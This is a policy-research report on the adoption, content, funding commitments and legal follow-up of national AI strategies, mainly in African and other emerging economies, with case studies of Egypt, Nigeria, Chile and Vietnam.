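It is unclear how much donors influence which countries adopt strategies. JICA alone has worked in more than 150 countries, and help this widely available cannot by itself explain why Zambia has a strategy and neighbouring Malawi does not. Donors may also respond to governments that have already decided to write a strategy, in which case their help would improve the text or speed up its writing without affecting whether it exists. Telling these possibilities apart would require a record of which governments received help, and when.

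Donors could still matter a lot in the poorest countries, where a ministry might otherwise have nobody to work on a strategy. They could also make strategies more alike by bringing the same consultants and templates to several countries. Some of the similarity between neighbours' strategies would then come from shared advisers rather than imitation.

### What a statistical study would have to do

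The reasons given so far are based on counts, dates and comparisons of texts. A regression could compare how much each one matters, but no published one appears to cover adoption in low-income countries. The closest work in progress is *The politics of AI governance*, a project at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School. It examines how AI policies spread, how features of the policy and the adopting country affect that spread, and why some governments move from broad principles to concrete commitments while others don't. The project's public description includes no models or coefficients.

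A standard approach would be an event-history model, which estimates the chance that a country without a strategy adopts one in a given year. Suppose *p* is that chance for one country in one year. A simple version would be

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × income + *b*₂ × capacity + *b*₃ × neighbours + *b*₄ × donor help,

where *a* has a separate value for each year. These yearly values absorb events that affect every country at once, such as the launch of ChatGPT. "Neighbours" is the number of nearby countries that already have a strategy. If *b*₃ turned out to be 0.4 (an invented figure), each additional neighbour with a strategy would multiply the odds of adoption by about 1.5, with the other factors held constant.

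The main obstacle is that only 44 low- and middle-income countries had adopted a strategy by the end of 2025. A common rule of thumb is that a model of this kind needs about ten adoptions per factor, so 44 is only enough for the four factors above, without the yearly values. Including rich countries would add cases, but the estimates might then mostly describe Europe.

A positive value of *b*₃ wouldn't prove imitation either, because neighbouring countries often have the same donors, belong to the same regional bodies and face similar economic pressures. Any of these could lead them to adopt strategies at around the same time. The evidence for imitation would be stronger if a country's adoption followed that of its trade rivals or language partners more closely than that of its nearest neighbours. Testing this would require accurate adoption dates, which can be uncertain, as they are for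 Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

### Additions in 2026 and countries still without a strategy

Zimbabwe is the clearest addition since the end of 2025. Libya also counts if one accepts the OECD's date of 2025, and Tunisia if one accepts 2022. Adding all three would raise Faveri and Bhasin's total from 95 to 98. At the recent pace of about nine new strategies a year, the actual total probably passed 100 during 2026.

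More African countries are working towards AI strategies. Togo and Uganda told the Nairobi workshop that they were developing theirs. Uganda had made progress since the end of 2025, when, according to Faveri and Bhasin, its government and those of Gabon and Angola had only called for a strategy. Cameroon, Morocco, Mozambique and Tanzania were already drafting theirs by then. Mauritius, an early adopter, planned to update its 2018 strategy in 2026.

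Outside Africa, countries preparing their first strategy at the end of 2025 included Cambodia, Laos, Mongolia, Kazakhstan, Iraq, Honduras and Papua New Guinea. Some may have finished since, but a strategy can stay in preparation for years, so it would be premature to count these countries as adopters.

Faveri and Bhasin found no strategy, or any sign of one, in 75 of the 205 countries and territories at the end of 2025. A few of these, such as Abkhazia and Somaliland, are territories that most governments do not recognise as states. Many are very small, including most Pacific island states, several Caribbean ones and a few rich European microstates such as San Marino. Many others are low-income countries, mostly African, such as Chad, Mali, Niger, Burundi and Malawi.

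Bolivia, Ecuador, Guatemala and Paraguay have no national AI strategy, even though they are middle-income countries at peace, with populations of between about seven and 19 million, and several of their neighbours have strategies. Some of them may be pursuing AI through a digital plan instead.

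## What the strategies say: studies that code the texts

Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies, which means they marked which goals, measures and principles each text contains. They coded three regional strategies the same way, from the African Union, the European Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

### From a sentence to a category

Faveri and Bhasin sorted the content of each text into goals (what a government wants), approaches (how it plans to achieve them) and principles (standards it promises to uphold). They developed their categories by reading all the texts for recurring ideas, which they collected in a codebook of broad codes with more specific ones beneath them. They then read every text again and pasted each relevant passage into a spreadsheet beside its code. Finally, they replaced the passages with a 1 if a code was present and a 0 if it was absent.

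As an example, the table below matches the five objectives of Rwanda's National AI Policy to the codebook. The objectives are reprinted in Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, and the matches are not taken from Faveri and Bhasin's own record for Rwanda.

| Objective in Rwanda's policy | Closest code | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "Positioning Rwanda as Africa's AI lab and responsible AI champion" | Goal: become an AI leader (regional leader; responsible development) | Well |
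| "Building 21st century skills and AI literacy" | Goal: build capacity (through skills) | Well |
| "Creating an open, secure, trusted data ecosystem" | Approach: make data available and facilitate its use | Partly, because the code belongs to public sector adoption |
| "Driving public sector transformation to fuel AI adoption" | Approach: public sector AI adoption | Well |
| "Accelerating responsible AI adoption in the private sector" | Approach: invest in AI-related businesses | Poorly |

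The last objective is about ordinary companies using AI, but the nearest code is about investing in companies that work on AI, so readers might disagree on whether to accept the match or leave the cell at 0. The skills objective matches three codes, because the codebook lists skills as a goal, an approach and a principle, so one sentence about training could count three times.

Faveri and Bhasin do not report whether two people coding the texts separately would have chosen the same codes. This check would be most useful for the elements on which strategies differ. If two readers each mark a code in 96 percent of texts, they will agree on about 92 percent of texts by chance alone (0.96² + 0.04²). If they each mark a code in 31 percent of texts, chance agreement is only 57 percent. Agreement on 95 percent of texts would therefore be much stronger evidence of consistent coding for the second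 code than for the first.

Strategies that get the same score can also differ greatly. Rwanda wants to become "a global center for AI research and innovation", while Ireland wants to be an international leader in using AI to benefit its population. Both would get a 1 for wanting to become an AI leader, though Ireland could achieve its aim without having any of the world's best laboratories. Similarly, a strategy with a single line about skills gets the same score as one with a long chapter on them.

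### What most strategies contain

Almost every government that publishes a strategy promises to support research and use AI ethically. Governments agree much less about rights, security and the public's role.

| Element | Type | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Build capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
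| Respect for human dignity | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Human diversity and inclusion | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Encourage public consultations | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights and freedoms | Goal | 23 |
| National security, law and order | Goal | 15 |

The human rights figure of 23 governments covers only strategies that treat rights as something AI policy should achieve. The codebook has a separate principle for upholding rights, so more than 23 governments may mention human rights somewhere in their strategies.

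The consultation figure is similarly narrow. It counts governments that say in the text that they will consult people, and a government can consult widely on a draft without writing that down. Nigeria's four-day drafting workshop would not by itself be coded 1. The difference matters because Zable argues in *Missing Persons* that policy makers are likely to build trust if they inform, consult and involve citizens in decisions, which depends on whether officials actually ask people.

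A low count also does not prove that governments are neglecting a topic. Faveri and Bhasin point out that governments may deal with national security in a separate defence strategy, as Canada does. A government whose constitution already protects human rights might see no need to make them a goal of its AI policy.

The 74 texts cover fewer than 74 countries because some are second editions. Faveri and Bhasin say they excluded 11 strategies that were not in English, but their appendix marks the strategies of 20 countries as non-English. Six of those countries are in Latin America and the Caribbean, including Argentina, Chile and Colombia. If all six were excluded, the region's results would come only from Brazil, Jamaica, Mexico and Peru.

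Faveri and Bhasin conclude that national strategies are becoming more alike and that this accelerated after 2020. The better evidence for this is that mentions of two principles, explainability and reliability, rose notably after 2020. Totals for the whole period cannot show change over time, and support for research, which appears in 96 percent of strategies, had almost no room to spread.

Even there, the yearly totals depend on how many strategies came out each year, from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this but did not use percentages because some years have so few texts. Pooling the years would avoid the problem, since 35 of the strategies date from 2020 or earlier and 39 from later, enough for a rough comparison.

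### African strategies and the African Union's

African governments' strategies match the African Union's continental strategy in more than their goals. Both treat education, skills and research as central, and both include commitments to ethical use and data protection. Faveri and Bhasin found only a handful of approaches in the national strategies that the continental strategy lacks. The difference in principles they single out is that some governments want to attract AI specialists from abroad.

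In the other two regions, there are more gaps between the regional and national texts. EU member states mention human rights and national security as goals more often than the European Commission does, while the Commission puts more weight on diversity and inclusion. In the Nordic-Baltic region, the regional and national texts share only five goals and ten approaches.

This ranking is weak evidence about which regional body has the most influence. Faveri and Bhasin describe the Nordic-Baltic text as closer to a declaration of values than a plan, and a declaration will lack many of the measures in a national strategy even if governments follow it faithfully. The European text they used dates from 2025, after most member states had published their national strategies. The African comparison is also small, covering at most 11 of the 17 countries they count as adopters, because five have no accessible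 strategy and the appendix lists Côte d'Ivoire's as French.

### Development first, safety second

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, rated strategies and policy frameworks from 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. They read each document in full after deciding that the collection was too small and varied for software to sort.

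The study rated strategies on four scales: tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and how specific the text is about institutions and monitoring. Tone could be enthusiastic (AI is an opportunity), instrumental (AI is a development tool that needs managing) or cautious.

All 14 texts scored "high" for development. Nigeria's government ties AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Ethiopia's government hopes to make the country an African centre of excellence. Iluobe and Selvan think governments see AI first as a chance to develop and only then as a source of risk, because the wish to catch up with richer countries shapes the whole discussion. Tone varied a little more. Four strategies were enthusiastic (Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Ghana and Senegal), two were cautious (Morocco and South Africa) and the rest were instrumental.

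The ratings for safety differ much more.

| Attention to safety | Strategies and frameworks |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Iluobe and Selvan divide safety risks into two kinds. "Proximate" risks come from existing systems and include disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. "Structural" risks are longer-term and include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Governments that discussed safety wrote overwhelmingly about proximate risks. Nigeria's strategy, for instance, has a formal framework for assessing and classifying risks.

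How little the strategies say about structural risks depends partly on how "structural" is defined. Kenya's strategy discusses platform power and "data colonialism", roughly the idea that foreign companies extract a country's data much as colonial powers extracted raw materials. Iluobe and Selvan class both as near-term concerns, although they class technological dependency and concentrated power, which are similar, as structural.

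A government's speeches can also differ from its strategy. Ethiopia's strategy rates medium to high on safety, but its leaders' statements rate low. In their summary, Iluobe and Selvan group Ethiopia with the countries that focus mainly on adoption and South Africa with those more concerned with governance, even though Ethiopia's strategy has a higher safety rating than South Africa's. This grouping seems to reflect the speeches.

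One explanation is that safety is a luxury, which governments can consider once people have electricity and clinics. Iluobe and Selvan partly accept this but object that many of the harms have already occurred. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions. Iluobe and Selvan also argue that large technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent. The luxury explanation is still more convincing for structural risks, which have no obvious victims yet and which no African government could reduce alone.

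The study includes no rich countries, so it cannot show that African governments pay less attention to safety than others do. Iluobe and Selvan also say that Africa is not unique in putting adoption ahead of governance. All the texts scored "high" for development, so that scale can't distinguish an exceptional strategy from an ordinary one.

### Favourite sectors

Governments most often prioritize health in their AI strategies. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya counted the priority sectors in 30 national strategies from richer and poorer countries and found health listed in 25. Agriculture, education and manufacturing were each listed in 13, justice in only three, and e-commerce and trade in one.

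Health is a popular choice of sector, but a difficult one because it involves sensitive personal data. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya note that agriculture and the environment tend to have fewer regulatory requirements and need less personal data. They also suggest the courts for pilot projects, because case records are generally public. Few governments seem to have chosen sectors for these reasons.

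Malaysia's roadmap names agriculture, health, education and transport. Agriculture reflects the country's strength in palm oil, but the others would suit almost any country. The uses a strategy lists under each sector, such as managing agricultural supply chains in Malaysia's, are therefore a better guide to national priorities than the list of sectors.

Bjurman Bergman and Appaya also sorted the themes in the strategies' vision and mission statements. Their chart lists responsible and ethical AI, skills and research first, and data sovereignty, governance and infrastructure last. Vision statements rarely mention physical infrastructure such as power lines, so its low position doesn't mean that governments ignore it. A count of themes across whole documents could rank them quite differently.

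### Do poorer countries write different strategies?

Poorer countries' strategies cover much the same broad themes as those of richer countries. Radu compares 25 countries at different income levels. Governments across that range were dealing with retraining workers, governing data and the environmental cost of large models, though their solutions differed. Most strategies emphasised research capacity and computing infrastructure, usually through partnerships with companies. A minority of countries wanted to lead on technical standards, and the rest accepted existing international ones. Few strategies gave environmental sustainability much space.

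In *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, 2026), Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then sorted countries with similar profiles into four groups. Each group contains both rich and poor countries, which suggests that income does not determine what governments write.

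| Group | Some rich members | Some low- and middle-income members |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, leaning to ethics and regulation | Germany, Canada, Saudi Arabia | Malaysia, Mexico |
| Growth-oriented, with climate and data | United States, Britain, Sweden | Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, leaning to the economy and public services | Japan, Singapore, Estonia | China, India, Peru |
| Little on any theme | Finland, United Arab Emirates | Jamaica, Malawi |

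Antoine and Chalmers mainly tested the popular idea that countries follow an American, European or Chinese model. They found no such blocs. EU members are spread over several groups, and India and Japan are in the same group as China.

The boundaries between the groups are less firm than a table suggests. Methods that sort items into groups usually produce groups even when the items differ only by degree. The choice of document also affects where a country is placed. Antoine and Chalmers used the American action plan of 2025 and say that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere. Their map of the results plots the balance between governance and growth against emphasis on delivery. Growth and innovation count towards both axes, so the two are not independent.

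Researchers at George Mason University used topic modelling, in which software identifies topics from words that tend to occur together. They report a more conventional result, that countries in familiar groups and regions have similar policies. The results may differ because the methods measure different things. Topic models compare vocabulary, which neighbouring governments often share. Antoine and Chalmers designed their scoring so that two countries could score similarly even if they used different words.

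Using software to code texts introduces its own errors. MIT researchers used language models to classify AI governance documents, and their *AI Governance Map* reports that the models tended to mark a subject as covered merely because the document contained governance-related language. The same error in a study of strategies would make vague texts look more thorough than they are.

Richer and poorer countries differ more in what their governments mean by a theme than in the themes themselves. Canada's 2022 strategy and Jamaica's 2024 strategy both promise to build capacity, but in Canada this means higher productivity through excellent research, while in Jamaica it means digital literacy for ordinary citizens. Poorer governments don't always set more modest goals, though. Rwanda, for example, has global ambitions.

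These are single examples, so they can't show how common such differences are. Faveri and Bhasin do not break down their results by income, and Bjurman Bergman and Appaya do not break down their sector counts that way. Anyone with the underlying spreadsheets could sort the strategies by World Bank income group and fill this gap fairly quickly.

There is even less evidence on how strategies in emerging economies change from one edition to the next. In *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, Radu examined a dozen countries' strategies from 2017 to 2019 and described "hybrid governance", in which public and private bodies shape AI policy together, from drafting a strategy to creating oversight bodies. In the later *The second generation of national AI strategies*, Radu studied eight countries that had updated their plans by 2022 and asked whether the new texts strengthened this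 arrangement or showed a turn to "AI nationalism". All eight, including Estonia and Singapore, are high-income. Egypt, which published a new strategy in 2025, would now make a useful comparison.

### Are the texts copied?

Governments may write such similar strategies because they copy from one another, or because they face the same problems or hire the same advisers.

Common elements are almost useless for distinguishing between these explanations. If 68 of 74 strategies mention ethical use, two strategies picked at random will both mention it 84 percent of the time, even if nobody involved has read the other text. For national security, which appears in 15, the figure is 4 percent. A shared rare element is therefore much better evidence of a connection, though two countries with hostile neighbours might still include national security independently.

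Advisers give governments good reasons to write similar strategies. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya wrote a handbook for officials drafting new strategies, and derived its building blocks from what more than 30 existing ones most often contained. A ministry that follows the handbook will produce a text resembling earlier strategies even if nobody there has read them. Officials are supposed to adapt the blocks to their country, but leaving them unchanged takes less work.

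Consultants' advice can have the same effect. BCG's *Framing a National AI Strategy with ASPIRE* recommends choosing priority sectors, often five to seven, by three criteria: how well a sector fits the country's priorities, how ready it is to use AI, and how well AI has already worked in that sector around the world. Only the third is the same for every client, and it would push governments towards health whether or not they had seen a neighbour's list.

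Researchers at George Mason University found that the World Bank's approach to AI shares much with that of many developing countries. The Bank helps governments draft strategies, so its staff may have passed on their ideas. But the Bank and these governments both write about poor countries' problems, which could produce the same resemblance without any influence from the Bank.

Coding a passage as a 1 discards its wording, so a proper test of copying would use the original text. A researcher could split each strategy into overlapping sequences of, say, eight words and calculate the share that appears in an earlier strategy. Stock phrases and quotations from international agreements would produce some overlap even without copying, so the researcher would have to compare the result with the overlap between countries that have no known connection. The test would miss some copying across languages,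 for example if officials in Senegal translated passages from an English document into French.

None of the coding studies described here reports a test like this. Faveri and Bhasin kept the passages that support their codes, so they already have some of the material for one. Until someone runs such a test, shared problems and shared advice explain the evidence at least as well as copying does. Copying would not always be bad, since a small ministry that borrows a good section on data protection has more time for other work.

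### Mentions and commitments

HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, observed that early strategies often combined grand ambitions with vague specifications and gave little idea of how to achieve them. Coding the texts can hide this, because an ambition counts as present whether or not the strategy includes a plan to achieve it.

Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments use ethical language without making substantive commitments. They point out that nearly all strategies mention ethical use but fewer than half mention human dignity or diversity. This compares general words with more specific ones, so it doesn't show what governments do. A government could score better by adding a sentence on dignity to its next edition without changing its practices, and another might enforce strict rules on hospital software without ever using the word.

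Some studies do more than count themes. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rated strategies high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management and capacity development. A scale like this can distinguish a passing mention from a full chapter, but it requires more judgement from coders. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, compared strategies' objectives with the instruments meant to achieve them, which should reveal goals with no measure attached. Their results are hard to check because they give their sample only as "15-20" strategies. Their approach is still more useful than counting themes for judging whether a government has thought about how to reach its goals.

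## How firm the commitments are: budgets, targets and investment measures

A strategy can cover every popular theme without requiring anyone to do anything. An investor or auditor could ask five questions to judge how firm its commitments are.

1. Does it provide money?
2. Does it say which body is responsible?
3. Does it set deadlines?
4. Does it include a target that outsiders can measure?
5. Does it contain a measure aimed at investors?

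The answer about money says most about a government's intentions, because even an uncommitted government can supply the other four at little cost.

### What digital strategies offer investors

No study seems to have examined these questions across a large set of AI strategies. The closest substitute is UNCTAD's *The investment dimension of digital strategies* (2025), which reviews general digital strategies. UNCTAD mapped 101 strategies in force in March 2025: 36 from developed countries, 45 from developing countries and 20 from the least developed countries. The sample covers about 60 percent of the countries that have a digital strategy.

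The share of developing countries with a digital strategy rose from 47 percent in 2017 to 86 percent in 2024. Among the least developed countries, it rose from 27 to 80 percent.

Across all countries, the share of strategies that mention foreign investment as a source of finance rose only slightly, from 44 percent in 2017 to 48 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share with measures to make business easier for any company, such as online company registration or visas for skilled workers, rose from 37 to 87 percent.

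| What the strategy contains | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Priority sectors | 78% | 55% |
| Investment incentives | 83% | About 60% |
| An estimate of investment needs | 61% | 24% |
| A financing target or required amount | 69% | 23% |
| A mention of investment promotion agencies | 11% | 20% |

Omitting the amount of finance needed is a more serious gap in a strategy than omitting the investment promotion agency. Developing countries depend more on outside finance than rich countries do, yet fewer than a quarter of their strategies include the amount needed. The share that mention promotion agencies also looks low, given the large effects that Harding and Javorcik found when these agencies targeted particular sectors. But rich countries' strategies mention them even less often, and an agency can try to attract cloud companies whether or not a digital strategy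 mentions it.

UNCTAD gives no such percentages for AI strategies. It says only that they typically don't target foreign direct investment explicitly, although they deal with skills, infrastructure and rules that investors care about. The shares could well be lower than those for digital strategies, which usually include broadband networks that a ministry can cost fairly easily. Few officials know what "AI adoption in agriculture" should cost.

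UNCTAD also notes that some early adopters of digital strategies, including Kenya, Rwanda and Singapore, are now among the stronger performers in attracting digital investment. It does not compare them with late adopters, and their governments may already have been better organised before they adopted the strategies.

Investors tend to learn more of what they need to know from plans for a single industry than from national AI strategies. UNCTAD describes semiconductor strategies as more specific than AI strategies and closer to action plans. Pakistan's 2022 semiconductor plan, for instance, includes tax incentives, infrastructure in special economic zones and investment promotion offices abroad.

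In 2016 the government of the Chinese province of Guizhou launched a strategy to attract data centres with tax incentives, cheap land and faster permits. Apple, Huawei and Tencent set up data centres there, and by 2024 the province had about 23 percent of China's computing power. The strategy was only partly responsible, because Guizhou also had cheap hydropower and a cool climate, and a later national policy moved computing to western provinces.

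### How governments plan to measure progress

Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, looked for indicators that Brazil could use to monitor its strategy. They selected 13 countries and found strategies for all but South Africa. They searched these strategies for 56 indicators proposed by a Brazilian research body and noted others missing from that list.

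Five of the 12 strategies relied on indicators systematically: those of Argentina, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Korea. France, India and the United Kingdom planned to define some. Australia, Chile, China and the United States neither used indicators nor planned to. Pelissari and colleagues write that nine countries used or planned indicators, but they list only eight.

Nine indicators recurred often enough for them to call these highly relevant:

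- companies using AI
- AI skills that employers ask for in job advertisements
- AI researchers
- AI articles and papers
- AI patents
- scientific collaboration networks
- people with postgraduate degrees in AI
- postgraduate programmes in AI
- technical programming courses

"Often" is relative here. The indicator on job advertisements was among the most common, and it appeared in only five countries' documents.

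Seven of the nine indicators count research or training, which universities and statistical offices already record, and none measures money. Pelissari and colleagues added 21 more indicators from the strategies, including public and private spending on AI research and investment in start-ups. None of these singles out foreign investment, so a government could report on all 30 without finding out whether foreign investors had responded to its strategy.

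Having many indicators does not guarantee that a government can use them. Argentina's 2019 plan had more than 70 for its 79 actions but did not say where the data would come from. Pelissari and colleagues were also generous to some countries. When a strategy had no indicators, as was the case with India's, they matched their list to actions for which an indicator was easy to imagine.

The sample contains no low-income country, and some countries were included because they lead in AI. The clearest leaders, China and the United States, had no indicators in their strategies. Indicators are evidently not necessary for success, at least in a country so large that investors have plenty of other evidence about it. A smaller country with little record in AI has more to gain from publishing figures that outsiders can check.

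### Egypt, Nigeria and Chile

The table shows how three strategies score on the five questions. Chile is a high-income country, so it serves only as a comparison. The scores for Egypt come from the strategy's own text, while those for Nigeria and Chile also draw on official descriptions, related plans and outside reviews. A dash means this evidence is inconclusive.

| Question | Egypt (2025–2030) | Nigeria (2025–2029) | Chile (2024 update) |
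|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Partly: aims for a fund of $430–860 million but allocates nothing | No dedicated funding | – |
| Responsible body | Partly: a national council oversees the strategy, but few tasks have an owner | Yes, for the strategy as a whole | Yes: the science ministry leads and 14 ministries monitor progress |
| Deadlines | Partly: goals for years one, three and five, but few dates for tasks | Partly: a five-year period, with criticism of missing timelines | Yes: 100 of 177 actions due by 2026 |
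| Measurable target | Yes, but with inconsistent definitions | – | Yes, for actions completed |
| Measure for investors | Yes: one of its 21 initiatives | Partly: a body to raise resources | Yes, in a separate data centre plan |

The Government of Egypt's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, now in its second edition, calls funding crucial and asks for "ambitious, multi-year funding targets". Its main figure is a national AI fund of $430 million to $860 million. This is a benchmark, based on the strategy's claim that countries trying to catch up in AI invest about 0.1 to 0.15 percent of their GDP. The dollar range doesn't match those percentages. If $430 million is 0.1 percent of Egypt's GDP, then 0.15 percent would be $645 million, not $860 million.

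Egypt's strategy breaks its initiatives into actions and gives each one a deliverable, but its tables have no columns for the responsible body, the date or the cost. A few actions do come with a responsible body or a deadline. The communications and finance ministries are to set up a fund for start-ups, and a framework for cooperation between companies and universities is due within six months. The broader goals include rising from 52nd place in a global AI ranking to 45th after one year, 32nd after three and 20th after five. A rank also depends on what other countries do, so Egypt could carry out its whole plan and still miss this goal.

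Some of the other numerical targets are ambiguous. The strategy says that the number of AI professionals will "double to 30,000" by 2030, which implies about 15,000 now. But a note near the end gives the current number as 1,401, which would make the target a twentyfold increase. One passage says that 36 percent of the public will have access to AI products, while another says that over 36 percent will "acknowledge AI development". An auditor would have to settle these definitions before measuring progress.

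Egypt's measures for investors are an exception to UNCTAD's general description. One initiative proposes workshops for venture capital firms, a platform to introduce them to start-ups, clearer investment rules, tax breaks and marketing abroad. Another part of the plan calls for partnerships with the largest cloud companies. However, two of the deliverables, "Informed VC community" and "Global investment attraction", are too vague to verify. The government also says it will give high priority to keeping data inside the country, which could persuade a cloud company to build there or deter one that prefers to serve the region from a single site elsewhere.

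Nigeria's draft strategy, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), already had chapters on implementation and risks. The version published in September 2025 puts the communications ministry in charge and makes the national information technology agency a key implementing body, according to the OECD's database entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026).

Lack of funding is the main weakness. *Funding gap threatens Nigeria’s AI growth despite strong implementation* (Ozibo, 2025) reports that a review of African AI policy found that Nigeria was active in carrying out AI projects but that its strategy lacked dedicated funding. A few months earlier, before the final version of the strategy came out, Okeke had criticised the lack of funding mechanisms and detailed timelines.

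Some money did follow the draft. Google's *Calling the Next Generation of AI Innovators* invited start-ups to apply to a 100 million naira AI fund that the company set up with the government, worth only about $60,000 at the exchange rate of the time. A larger source could be the National AI Trust, a body of ten AI experts and two ministers. The OECD says its mandate includes raising resources and overseeing AI development, but this does not guarantee it a budget.

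Nigeria has also involved potential investors in a way that the five questions don't cover. NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), the final text from the country's national AI centre, lists 151 contributors, more than 20 of whom worked for Amazon, Google, Huawei, Meta or Microsoft. Their involvement let these companies learn about the government's plans directly and may help to attract investment, but it also gave them a chance to shape policies that will affect them.

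NCAIR's progress report, *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026), includes more than 120 active start-ups, more than ten major conferences and a Nigerian start-up's fourth place in a test of AI spreadsheet tools. These may be real achievements, but without a target set in advance, a reader can't tell whether 120 start-ups is good or bad. Nor can a reader tell how many would have existed without the strategy.

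Chile's 2021 AI policy runs to 2031, and the decree approving its update, *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación, 2025), keeps that horizon. A new president took office in 2022 and revised the policy instead of dropping it, which should reassure investors who worry about changes of government.

Chile's deadlines are firmer than Egypt's. Marca Chile's *With more than 100 actions committed to by 2026, Minister of Science* (2024), an announcement from the country's promotion agency, reports that the policy has 177 actions. The government promised to complete 100 of them before President Boric left office, so voters and journalists could judge the government that made the promise. The other 77 were left to later governments. Completed actions are outputs, and counting them does not show whether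 the policy changed outcomes.

Chile makes its most direct offer to investors outside its AI policy, in its National Data Centres Plan for 2024 to 2030. UNCTAD reports that the plan explicitly aims to attract investment and promises faster permits and updated incentives.

### When vagueness is reasonable

Governments can reply that a loose strategy is sensible when technology changes quickly. In *Egypt National AI Strategy, 2nd Edition (2025-2030)* (2026), a contribution to an ITU study group, Egypt's government explains that it issued a new edition because AI is "a fast-moving and dynamic field". The first edition came out in 2021, before ChatGPT, and a detailed list of commitments from that year would soon have been out of date. Chile updated its policy after three years for much the same reason. Pelissari and colleagues note that Brazil's government describes its strategy as a "living"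 document, which it is supposed to revise regularly.

Money may also come later because the ministry that writes a strategy rarely controls the budget, which the finance ministry and parliament usually settle year by year. Brazil, for example, published its strategy in 2021 and a plan with a budget of 23 billion reais in 2024. Monitoring can lag too. Canada launched its strategy in 2017 and published its first progress report in 2023. The first document alone may therefore understate a government's commitment.

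However, rapid technical change only justifies being vague about technology. A strategy can still state who will do each task, when the government will review it and how much it will spend next year. Egypt's strategy instead commits the country to developing a national foundation model (a large general-purpose AI system), a choice that technical progress could easily overtake, and gives most of its tasks no owner or date.

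A government can also fix a budget without deciding in advance what to buy. For example, it could reserve a yearly sum for computing power and let officials choose each year between renting capacity and buying chips. A strategy can reasonably give detailed plans for AI needs that change slowly, such as power lines and data protection offices, which take years to set up whichever models are popular at the time.

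If a government will commit the money in a later plan, its strategy can include a date for that plan. Without a date, an investor can't distinguish a plan that is late from one that nobody is writing. In an example with invented figures, an investor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a government will fund its strategy, and the government promises a costed plan within a year. Some 80 percent of governments that intend to provide the money would meet this deadline, compared with 20 percent of the others. If the plan appears on time, the investor's estimate should rise to 50 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate should fall to about 6 percent.

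## What governments did next: laws, agencies and reviews of implementation

If a national AI strategy has an effect, some of its promises should later become laws, working agencies and finished projects. Outsiders can check these more easily than investment, because governments publish dated records of most of them.

### The usual sequence and the legal record

In the usual account of AI regulation, a government first adopts ethical principles, then sets up a council or office to coordinate its AI work, passes a data protection law and finally drafts an AI bill. The easier steps come first, and each one prepares for the next. For example, a coordinating office can draft a bill, and a data protection authority learns to investigate and fine companies, which an AI regulator also has to do.

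*Strategy Without Statute*, an African Law Matters commentary on Zimbabwe, illustrates the value of this experience. The European Union had enforced its data protection regulation for more than six years before its AI Act came into force, yet in May 2026 it agreed to postpone some of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. Appaya and Ng warn that binding AI laws can soon become outdated and require a lot of resources to implement, which is another reason to leave them until last.

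Five emerging economies that recently took or prepared legal steps followed this order only loosely.

| Country | Data protection law | National AI strategy | AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2018 | 2021 | Bill, approved by the Senate in December 2024 |
| Kazakhstan | 2013 | In preparation at the end of 2025 | November 2025 |
| Peru | 2011 | Draft in 2021 | July 2023 |
| Vietnam | 2025 | 2021, update in preparation | December 2025 |
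| Zimbabwe | 2021 | Approved in October 2025, launched in March 2026 | None |

All of these countries except Vietnam had a data protection law before they had an AI strategy, so their strategies cannot have prompted those laws. The AI laws need closer examination, because a law that follows a strategy may have had another cause.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's government issued an AI strategy in January 2021, but the push for an AI law came mainly from the Communist Party. In December 2024 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, adopted Resolution 57 on science, technology and digital transformation. When the National Assembly passed the law a year later, the science minister said the country urgently needed it to "institutionalise the Politburo's resolutions", according to *Vietnam's first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (Vietnam Investment Review, 2025).

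Vietnam's AI strategy may have contributed to the law, since it listed a legal framework for AI among its tasks and Vietnam Law Magazine cites it alongside the party's resolutions as background to the law. But according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the government told the science ministry to draft the law only in late August 2025. That was more than four years after the strategy and about eight months after Resolution 57, so the timing fits the resolution better as an explanation.

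The law then moved quickly. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, a three-week public consultation began on 29 September, the bill was introduced to the National Assembly on 27 November, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 December. VietNamNet reported that 429 of the 434 deputies who took part in the vote were in favour.

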